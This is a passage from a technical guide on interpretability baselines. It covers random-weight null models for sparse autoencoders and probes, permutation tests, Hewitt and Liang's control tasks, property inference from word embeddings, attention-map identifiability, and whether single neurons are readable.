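SAEs from trained and random models had similar average scores at most sizes and layers, well above those from the noise control. They also rebuilt the activations with broadly similar accuracy. The features that Heap and colleagues print from random models mostly score between 0.65 and 0.97. One, from a model with every weight redrawn, responds to the word "vegetables" and scores 0.96. Another responds to the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "parcourez". Llama described it as responding to polite expressions of gratitude, which is plainly wrong, but the description still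 scored 0.946.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the random network passes on structure that was already in its input. Suppose z is a long list of the properties a token might have, nearly all of them zero, and a matrix D packs the list into a shorter vector, x = Dz. A layer of random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

which is the same sparse list, packed differently. An SAE that could unpack x may be able to unpack Wx as well. Real layers aren't purely linear, but in small experiments a random MLP also kept this kind of structure, and sometimes its output looked even sparser than its input. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result comes from preserving structure and how much from adding it.

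The trained and random models did separate on another measure. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activation spreads over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "vegetables" has H = 0. In random models H stayed low at every depth, so most features were detectors for one token or a few. In trained models it rose in later layers. Some features of the largest trained model responded to many different tokens and still had descriptions that scored well, which suggests that they track something more abstract than a word. In the random models, the descriptions generally got worse as the features spread over more tokens.

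The similar averages don't show that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that reading. Features for single tokens are easy to describe, and a random network has plenty of them. Anyone using description scores as evidence about learned computation should report them separately for features that respond to many tokens, alongside the same scores from a random model. Randomising the directions inside the SAE while leaving the model unchanged is a separate check.

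### Turning the comparison into a test

Whether two scores are "similar" depends on how much random models differ among themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a formal test. The user chooses a statistic T that is higher when the explanation fits better, such as a probe's accuracy on new data, and calculates it for the trained model (T_obs). The user then creates B random models, runs the whole method on each, and gets B more values, T₁ to T_B. These are the null distribution, and the p-value is

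p = (1 + number of random models with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference to the score, the trained model would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of B + 1 models. Its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1), which is the smallest possible value of p. This minimum is about 0.048 with B = 20 and about 0.0099 with B = 100.

Suppose the probe has 84% accuracy on the trained model, and 20 random copies of the model give accuracies from 71% to 79%, with an average of 75%. No copy reaches 84%, so p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy had scored 85%, p would be 2/21 ≈ 0.095. With 20 copies, p is below 0.05 only if the trained model scores higher than all of them.

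Testing several layers separately requires more random copies. A user who tests 12 layers and divides the threshold by 12 needs p to be below about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random copies. It takes less computation to define T as the best accuracy over all 12 layers and to search for the best layer in each random copy too. Then 20 copies are enough again, because the trained model and every random copy are each scored on the best of 12 layers.

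The p-value is a poor measure of the size of the difference. The probe scores 34 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing, and the random copies average 25 points above it, so training adds 9 points.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem using BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomised. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. They correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p < 0.05, though a standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove them, as it did for the salmon.

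But a probe trained on the same random activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help, because the random activations do contain information about sentiment. "Wonderful" and "awful" have different vectors even when the vectors are random, and the average over a sentence retains some information about which words were in the sentence.

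A larger version of the experiment used 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none significantly beat the probes on random copies, although the gap grew in later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random ones. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is available from the tokens themselves and passes through random layers.

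In the third experiment, the researchers tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. An earlier study had taken success at this task as a sign that language models contain a map of the world. This time the researchers kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (R² ≈ 0.45), and the outputs of the random layers accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the null distribution. So the trained layers add spatial information, but much of the apparent map was already in the token vectors for the place names.

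The paper says that no dead salmons can remain after a test against fully random networks. This is too strong, because the test only limits how often they remain. At a threshold of 0.05, up to one random network in twenty will still pass by chance, and more may pass if the user tries several statistics and keeps the best.

### Which null model to use

Randomising everything is only one option, and the choice of null model determines what a difference in scores can mean.

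| Null model | What it keeps | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | Does the result depend on anything the model learned? |
| Layers random, token vectors trained | Also what the model learned about single tokens | Do the layers add to what the token vectors contain? |
| New random vector for each token | The trained layers, but no stable identity for any word | Does the result depend on which words are in the text? |
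| One block of layers reinitialised | The rest of the trained model | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Activations randomly rotated | All distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on particular neurons? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the model had learned by then | Did the result appear before the model had the ability in question? |

The check can be uninformative if the null doesn't suit the claim. For example, a random rotation multiplies every activation x by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which turns the activations without stretching them. If a linear probe computes w·x before the rotation, a probe with weights Qw computes the same value afterwards, because (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x. An ordinary linear probe therefore gets the same score by construction, so this null can't test the probe's result. The same rotation is a good test of the claim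 that neuron 512 detects negation, because it mixes that neuron with all the others.

Reinitialising one block has the opposite difficulty. The residual stream carries information from earlier layers around the block, so a probe on a later layer may score almost as well as before. This shows that the probe doesn't require what the block learned, but not that the block does nothing.

A fully random model is often too weak a comparison for testing claims about behaviour. It produces gibberish, so it never shows the behaviour being explained, such as refusing harmful requests or completing a sentence with the right name. Heap and colleagues met a version of this problem with a standard SAE measure, which tests how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. The measure is meaningless for a model that could not predict text to begin with. A partly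 trained checkpoint that writes fluent English but does not yet have the behaviour is a stricter comparison. Pythia's developers published partly trained checkpoints, but most companies do not.

The result also depends on how the user draws the random weights. When Heap and colleagues matched the mean and variance of the random weights to those of the trained weights, the random models resembled the trained models more closely than the untrained originals did, probably because training changes the size of the weights. A random model with weights of the wrong size may differ from the trained model for that reason alone, which makes the test too easy to pass.

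### When the null scores high but below the trained model

In many experiments, the random model scores well above chance and the trained model scores higher. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for meaningful features in the individual dimensions of language models, is typical. On three models, its average scores were 0.80, 0.76 and 0.84 after training, and 0.61, 0.60 and 0.68 with random weights, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random models' scores to similarities between token vectors that persist through random layers. Subtracting the random score leaves between about half and two thirds of each trained model's margin over chance.

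The first question is whether the gap between trained and random models is larger than the differences among random models. *The Signs Were Always There* used one random copy of each model, so its formal test could not give any model a p-value below 1/2, however large the gap. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) scored networks on how well their activations match recordings of human brain activity. On one benchmark, networks trained on simple stories scored 0.057 higher than random networks (95% interval 0.022 to 0.092), but p was 0.145 after correction for the study's twelve comparisons. The networks trained on stories scored 0.053 higher than networks trained on computer code, a slightly smaller gap, yet the corrected p was about 0.0000002. The p-values differ so much because the trained networks had consistent scores, while there were only a few random networks and their scores varied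 a lot.

If the gap between the trained and randomised models is reliable, the user can report it as the finding, and should give both accuracies. In the film-review example, training raised the probe's accuracy from about 75% to 84%. Writing only that "the model represents sentiment with 84% accuracy" would attribute all of that accuracy to training, even though the probe reaches about 75% on a randomised model.

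The information behind the first 75% is in the activations, and the trained model may well use it, so it would also be a mistake to dismiss that 75% as an artefact. Subtracting the random network's score from the trained model's does not show how the trained model gets its score. The trained model might discard the traces of individual words in its early layers and work out the sentiment afresh. All 84% would then depend on learned computation, even though a random network can reach 75% in another way.

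A harder task can help tell these apart. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using a property that a linear probe can't read from the tokens. For sentiment, that could mean pairs such as "The plot was good, not bad" and "The plot was bad, not good", which contain the same words in a different order. A probe on the random copies should do little better than guessing on these pairs. If the probe on the trained model still scores 80%, that is much better evidence that the model's layers learned to combine words.

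## Shuffling labels and perturbing inputs: probes, embedding maps and attention maps

A probe is itself a trained model, and a large one can learn a task with little help from the way the language model organises its activations. To find out how much of the accuracy comes from the probe itself, the user trains the same probe on meaningless labels without changing the language model. Running the probe on a randomised copy of the language model doesn't show this.

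Shuffling the labels across all the examples tests very little. A probe trained on shuffled labels learns nothing that helps it with new examples, so it will score at chance on them however powerful it is. A chance score therefore doesn't show that the probe is too weak to memorise, though a higher score means there is a mistake, such as scoring the probe on examples it trained on.

### Control tasks and selectivity

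Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, attached the random labels to words instead of examples. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as plural noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew one of these tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and kept it for every occurrence. If "dog" drew the past-tense tag, it was a past-tense verb in every sentence. A probe can apply this to new sentences, but only by recognising "dog" and remembering its tag, because nothing about the word predicts it. Then:

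selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They compared a linear probe with an MLP that had 1,000 hidden units:

linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

MLP probe: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The MLP scores a tenth of a point higher on the real task, but it also memorised arbitrary tags for nearly every word. Its 97.3% is therefore much weaker evidence than the linear probe's score that ELMo organises words by part of speech. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP also often mistagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe made this mistake less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP found separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, then combined them itself.

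Shrinking the MLP to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. A sensible approach is to start with a linear probe and, if a larger one seems necessary, to shrink it until accuracy on the real task starts to fall.

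Accuracy on the control task has a ceiling, because a probe can't learn the tag of a word that is absent from its training data. Suppose 97% of the words in the test set also occur in the training set, and guessing is right 10% of the time for the rest. The best possible control accuracy is then 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 97.3%. In a small dataset where many test words are missing from the training set, the ceiling is lower, and the probe will look more selective for that reason alone.

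Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Several studies had found that probes read parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. With a linear probe, the accuracies were 97.2% and 96.6%, but the selectivities were 26.0 and 31.4. Hewitt and Liang attribute the reversal to word identity, which is easier to read from the first layer and helps a lot in guessing a word's part of speech. They also probed an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. It reached 96.3%, so on accuracy alone ELMo's second layer seems to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But the untrained network's selectivity was only 20.6, which suggests that its probe relied much more on recognising words.

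### The limits of selectivity

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best probe for such a task is a lookup table, and a probe that can learn one may not rely on one in the real task.

The control score also depends on the language model, since a probe can only memorise tags for words it can recognise in the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that reads out properties by prompting the model. The method's accuracy on a control task was 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By this measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that control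 accuracy can't be attributed to the probe alone.

One alternative, proposed in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), is to measure how few bits are needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits that describe the probe. A probe that memorises needs a long description even if it is accurate. The paper reports that this measure doesn't require the careful tuning of probe size that selectivity does.

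There is no standard pass mark for selectivity, and it can be negative. When Hewitt and Liang probed for grammatical links between words, one MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. Barez and colleagues reasonably take low selectivity to mean that the probe may have exploited something irrelevant. But a control task only tests for the shortcut built into it, in this case memorising words, so they go too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property. The lie-detection probes that had learned to recognise a character's prompt could have passed a word-level control and still failed to detect lies.

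The control should therefore target the shortcut that worries the user. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One control gives every activation at the same position the same random label, which measures how well the probe can tell positions apart. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. This leaves position as predictive of success as before but removes any other relationship between the activations and success. All 50 probes outperformed this second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

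The same idea works for a probe that predicts the sentiment of film reviews. If the dataset has many reviews of each film, the probe may have learned which films are popular. Shuffling the labels among reviews of the same film keeps each film's average rating but removes the link between the rating and what the reviewer wrote.

### Information that the model doesn't need

Even a selective probe may find information that the model never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some networks trained on about 70,000 pairs written entirely in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task, and others trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The researchers then probed all the networks for tense, using different verbs to train and test the probe so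 that the probe could not succeed by memorising verbs.

The probes did about equally well on both kinds of network. In one recurrent design, probe accuracy was 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after training on the past tense alone. Guessing would give 50%. Results were similar when the probes predicted whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the same two accuracies were 63.8% and 63.1%. Both are still above chance, but the researchers' automatic method for identifying tense agreed with the benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got into the past-tense data.

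Their artificial task avoids this problem. A network had to classify whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still identify the strings containing a c with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, so a large language model may retain a great deal.

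These networks are much simpler than current language models, but *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2026) reports a similar gap in transformers trained on gene activity in single cells. A linear probe recovered a summary of the cell's state with an R² of 0.87. Swapping the activations of two cells along the probe's directions transferred only 0.23% of the difference in output, less than swapping them along three random directions did. Shuffling labels can't expose this problem, because the activations do contain the information. The user has to change or remove it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

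### Predicting human features from word embeddings

Property inference is a form of probing with thousands of labels at once. The user takes a word's embedding, the vector that the model looks up before its first layer, and tries to predict how people describe the word. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) applied this method to BERT while studying how language models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog, and concluded that the method had failed. Most of their numbers come from *Prediction is not Explanation*, a fuller study by an overlapping team (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025).

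The descriptions come from datasets called feature norms. For the McRae norms, volunteers listed 2,526 different features of 541 nouns, such as "bird" for "raven". The Buchanan norms list features of 4,436 concepts. For the Binder norms, people rated 534 words on scales such as taste and brightness, and the study used 62 of those scales.

Herasimchyk and colleagues used a regression that compresses the 768 numbers in each embedding to a few dimensions (25 for McRae) and predicts every feature from those. They tested it on words that it had not trained on. For McRae and Buchanan, they took the ten features with the highest predictions and calculated an F1 score. If h of the ten are correct and the word has n features in all, then

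F1 = 2h / (10 + n)

The average McRae noun has 13.4 features, so an F1 of 0.25 means about three correct features out of ten. For Binder, the score is the rank correlation ρ between predicted and actual ratings.

They then replaced the real features with various kinds of nonsense. They also calculated a ceiling for nearly every version by giving the regression the feature table as both input and output, so that it had all the information it could want. The ceilings are in brackets:

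| What the regression had to predict | McRae (F1) | Buchanan (F1) | Binder (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real features | 0.25 (0.27) | 0.18 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.90) |
| Shuffled: random features, same number per word | 0.10 (0.13) | 0.06 (0.11) | 0.30 (0.59) |
| A random number in every cell | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.01 (0.52) |
| Real features with random categories | 0.23 | – | – |
| Difference in length between word and feature name | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.71 (0.73) |

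Even with the answers as input, the regression reaches a ceiling of only about three in ten McRae features correct. This is partly because 67% of the features each belong to only one noun, so when that noun is in the test set, no training example has the feature. But these features account for only about 1,700 of the 7,259 noun-feature pairs, so most of the loss must have other causes, probably including compressing 2,526 features into 25 dimensions. The ceiling is therefore specific to this regression and its settings. On Buchanan, using 300 dimensions instead of 80 raised the real score from 0.18 to 0.21, though the numerical error on new words also rose slightly.

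**Random numbers** are the standard baseline, but comparing property inference with them is uninformative here. Property inference looks excellent on McRae, scoring 0.25 against the baseline's 0.01, but the baseline's ceiling is also 0.01, so the regression would have failed with any embeddings. A user who had calculated only the baseline score, and not its ceiling, would have missed this.

**Shuffled features.** *LLMs Explain't* describes the shuffled features as reaching "nearly the same scores" as the real ones. On McRae, the real features score 0.25 and the shuffled ones 0.10, or roughly three correct features in ten against one. The description fits better when each score is taken as a percentage of its ceiling, which gives 93% for the real features and 77% for the shuffled ones. The real features still do better, and the gap is wider on the other datasets (82% against 55% on Buchanan,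 and 82% against 51% on Binder).

The raw scores are the right comparison for deciding whether the embeddings carry any information about these features. Real features have regularities that help the regression compress them. For example, things with feathers tend to have beaks. Shuffling destroys these regularities, which lowers the ceiling, so dividing each score by its own ceiling cancels part of the difference that the test is meant to detect. By the raw scores, BERT's embeddings do carry such information. We can't tell how much from a score of 0.25 under a ceiling of 0.27, because the regression loses most of the information even when its input contains all of it.

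The shuffled score of 0.10 is also suspiciously high. If each noun's features were drawn uniformly at random from all 2,526, ten guesses about a new noun would include about 0.05 correct ones on average, for an F1 of about 0.005. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the score to the sparseness of the table, but sparseness alone can't make an independent random draw predictable. Perhaps the shuffling kept common features common, in which case guessing those features for every noun would raise the score. A baseline that ignores the embeddings and always guesses the ten most common features would show how much of each score, real or shuffled, comes from feature frequency.

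**Random categories.** The researchers replaced only the category features, so a raven might become a fruit, a musical instrument and a building while keeping its other features. The score fell from 0.25 to 0.23. *LLMs Explain't* infers that the method is insensitive to meaning, but the score averages over all the features, most of which were still correct. Scoring the category features separately, before and after the change, would be a much better test.

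**Letter counts.** On Binder, the regression predicted differences in word length almost as well as it predicted human ratings. Herasimchyk and colleagues suspect this is because many features tie for the same rank. Another reason may be that a word's length fixes its entire ranking, so words of similar length have similar rankings. Word length isn't a strict negative control, because it is a real property that embeddings may well reflect. Still, the result shows that a ρ of 0.74 is not enough to conclude that embeddings contain the meanings people rated.

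Another measure separated real features from nonsense more clearly. For each word, Herasimchyk and colleagues counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours according to the predicted features were also neighbours according to the true ones. On Binder, the share was 0.56 for the real ratings and 0.30 for the letter counts. They conclude that the regression recovers which words are alike, but not which properties make them alike. But the separation isn't dependable. With a small neural network instead of the regression, the real features scored 0.36 on McRae and the letter counts 0.33.

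So the evidence supports the claim that BERT's embeddings predict human features better than chance, but not that they encode a particular feature, such as the ability to fly. Any method that recognises birds will predict that a raven can fly, so anyone making the second claim should test whether the method can tell ravens from penguins.

### Whether a position still stands for its word

*LLMs Explain't* also examines attention maps. A claim such as "this head links 'Labradoodle' to 'dog'" assumes that the vector at each position still represents that position's input word, even in deep layers, and that a large attention weight means a large influence.

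Abdelhalim and colleagues followed the residual stream through the network and report that the similarity between a token's activation and its original embedding "dropped substantially" by the middle layers. They also shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and found that the resulting maps still looked linguistically structured. They give no figures for any of these tests and don't explain how they judged that a map looked structured. A map can look structured even after changing a great deal, so the comparison also needs a measure of how much each map changed.

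A fall in similarity would not show that the word's identity was lost, either. A layer could reduce the similarity to zero just by rotating every vector, and a linear map could then undo the rotation and recover the word.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) allowed for this in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They ran 408 short texts of about 58 tokens each through BERT and tried to identify which of the text's input tokens each activation came from. Picking the most similar input vector worked well up to layer 4 and then got steadily worse, much as Abdelhalim and colleagues describe. But when Brunner and colleagues first trained a linear map to undo each layer's changes, they could identify 93% of the tokens even in the last layer.

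The words are still identifiable, but that doesn't mean that the vectors are mostly about them. Brunner and colleagues also estimated how much each input token i contributes to the activation e at position j:

c_ij = ‖∂e_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j/∂x_k‖

The numerator is the activation's sensitivity to small changes in token i, and the denominator is the total sensitivity to all tokens. Like any gradient, this measure captures only the effect of small changes. The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after one layer, 14.4% by layer 6 and 10.7% by layer 12. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the position's own token in 30% of cases. A line in a deep layer's attention map therefore connects two mixtures of words, and labelling each end with a single word can mislead.

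BERT is an old and fairly small model, so a user should repeat the test on the model in question:

1. Run several hundred sentences through the model. For each token, store the vector that the model first looked up and the activation after every layer.
2. Divide the data by sentence, so that tokens from one sentence never appear in both training and test sets. Brunner and colleagues used 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.
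3. For each layer, train a linear map from the activation to the looked-up vector at the same position.
4. Apply the map to the test sentences and find the closest looked-up vector in the same sentence by cosine similarity. Report how often it is the right token, alongside the rate without the map and the rate expected from guessing.
5. Train another map to recover the previous token from the same activation. If it does about as well, the position stands for its neighbour as much as for its own word.
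6. Calculate each token's contribution with the formula above.

The looked-up vectors should not include position information. Brunner and colleagues used vectors that did, so their map could have matched positions instead of words. They think this is unlikely to explain the whole result, because other research had found that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3. The map is also a probe and could have memorised common words. Reporting the rate separately for words that never occurred in the training sentences would help check for this.

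Replacing a word is a rougher check that needs neither a map nor gradients. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) swapped tokens for close alternatives in 500 inputs and measured how far BERT's activations moved in each layer. A user can measure the same thing at each position. If changing "dog" moves the activations at some other position more than those at its own, the label "dog" no longer describes that part of the map well.

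### Whether a large attention weight means a large influence

The best-known argument against this assumption is *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer, a common design before transformers. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights show which words matter, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

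Neither held consistently. On film reviews from IMDb, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the correlation between attention and the effect of deleting each word was about 0.3. In one negative review, most of the attention was on "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave essentially the same prediction. In a simpler network that did not mix information between words, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65. This fits the evidence on mixing in BERT, since a weight is easier to interpret when the vector it applies to is still mainly about one word.

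Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each review, without finding a network that would produce them. A network that adds up 179 words to reach a single yes-or-no score will allow many weightings with the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

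They also proposed tests that a user can run. One is to train the network with equal attention weights on every word. On sorting news articles, the F1 score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones, so the learned weights could explain little. On predicting diabetes from hospital records, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test is to retrain with different random seeds, which shows how much attention varies with the seed alone.

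Wiegreffe and Pinter's most informative test transfers the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this network too. On a diabetes task, the simpler network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with weights from the original network. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to make similar predictions to the original with very different attention weights. With weights from these networks, the simpler network scored only 0.503. On a task about types of anaemia, however, these weights did as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931), so the test gave no reason to prefer either explanation.

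Much of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Attention often qualifies if an explanation only has to pick out useful words. But Jain and Wallace's evidence is a serious problem for a user who wants to say that the model gave its answer because of a highlighted word, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply doesn't resolve it.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides argued mainly from experiments. Brunner and colleagues added a proof that applies to transformers. For a given token, let a be the list of attention weights in one head, and let T be a matrix with one row for each token that the head can read. The head's output is aT. The rank of T is at most the width of the head, which is 64 in BERT. If there are n tokens and n is greater than 65, there are at least n − 65 independent ways to change the weights by some ã such that

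(a + ã)T = aT

while the weights still sum to one. For a text of 128 tokens, that is at least 63. Small enough changes also keep every weight positive, so infinitely many attention maps give exactly the same output.

The proof means that part of what an attention map displays may have no effect, though the weights are still the ones the model computed. Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting that part before reading the map. When they did this for BERT, a well-known peak of attention on the markers that separate sentences disappeared from the middle layers. The corrected weights can be negative, so they no longer represent shares of attention.

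Other experiments support a middle position. In *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, Serrano (2024) changed attention weights in trained text classifiers and measured the effect on their predictions. Larger weights tended to matter more, but gradient-based rankings often predicted the effects better.

The study of single-cell transformers by Zhang and colleagues adds a control that is also useful for language models. Researchers have treated attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Zhang and colleagues split each head's attention map into the overall attention associated with each gene and the part specific to each pair. The overall levels alone distinguished 715 known regulatory pairs from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.80. The pair-specific part was close to chance, so the attention apparently reflected the prominence of individual genes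 rather than relationships between them.

An attention head that seems to link "Labradoodle" to "dog" may give "dog" a large weight from every word in the sentence. To test whether the link is real, a user can subtract the average weight that "dog" receives from the other words, then check whether the remainder disappears when an unrelated noun replaces "Labradoodle".

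## Checking learned features and their descriptions

Unlike a probe, which searches for a property the user has chosen, an SAE produces its own list of properties. The user therefore has to check both that the model represents these properties and that they are labeled correctly.

An SAE takes an activation x and computes a long list of numbers z, one per feature and nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the feature directions d, plus a constant:

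x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

The encoder is the part that computes z, and the decoder is the set of directions. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term grows with the number and strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Newer designs often limit the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest values of z for each activation.

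This objective does not depend on what the rest of the network does with x. Anyone who treats the features as the model's own units therefore assumes that the model builds each activation from a few directions from a fixed set, and that the dictionary with the lowest loss contains those directions. The second assumption can fail even when the first is true. Suppose a model has one direction r for "red" and another s for "square", both of length 1 and at right angles. A red square has the activation r + s. With separate features, the sum in the sparsity term is 1 + 1 = 2. A single "red square" feature of length 1, pointing halfway between the two, rebuilds the same activation with a sum of √2, or about 1.41. If red squares are common and the dictionary has room, training will favour the merged feature, although the model has no such unit.

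### Whether single neurons are too mixed to read

The usual reason for accepting these assumptions is that single neurons seemed even harder to interpret. For example, Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping directions. An SAE might then separate them.

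Researchers at two companies challenged this reason in late 2026. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for its most famous examples, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of these poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata treats these figures as rough because they depend on which weak activations the auditor ignores and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

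*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, where Cammarata works, reports more formal tests on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the rest, though some had mixed functions.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. Within each family of standard models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron is readable, then, the computation behind one token may be far too large to read.

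In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper.

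According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. The evidence that networks are this readable concerns neurons in the MLP layers, but many SAEs read the residual stream, which adds up the output of many neurons. Readable neurons therefore don't make those SAEs redundant.

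Still, a user can no longer assume that an SAE is necessary. Neurons are certainly parts of the model and need no extra training, so a sample of them is worth describing and scoring in exactly the same way as the SAE's features. If the features score no better, the user has little reason to accept the SAE's extra assumptions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, although they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

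### Recovering features that the researchers planted

The direct way to test an SAE is to give it activations made from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, so both settings matched how the data was made.

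They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average activation. To measure recovery, they found the learned direction closest to each true one.

When all the features were equally common, three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find them.

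In a second, more realistic version, the most common features were thousands of times as common as the rarest. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, which helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct the activations fairly well while missing nearly all the features. A high reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the features for a rare behaviour.

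Korznikov and colleagues argue that recovering features from real networks would be even harder, because those features are correlated. They may be right, but their artificial data are unusually crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions. Most of the SAEs they compared on a real language model had 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions. The exact recovery rates probably don't carry over to real networks, but the gap between reconstruction and recovery is hard to dismiss.

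### Comparing with a partly random SAE

Nobody knows the true features of a real model. For that case, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that keep some of their random starting values:

- a frozen decoder, whose feature directions stay random while the encoder learns when to use them;
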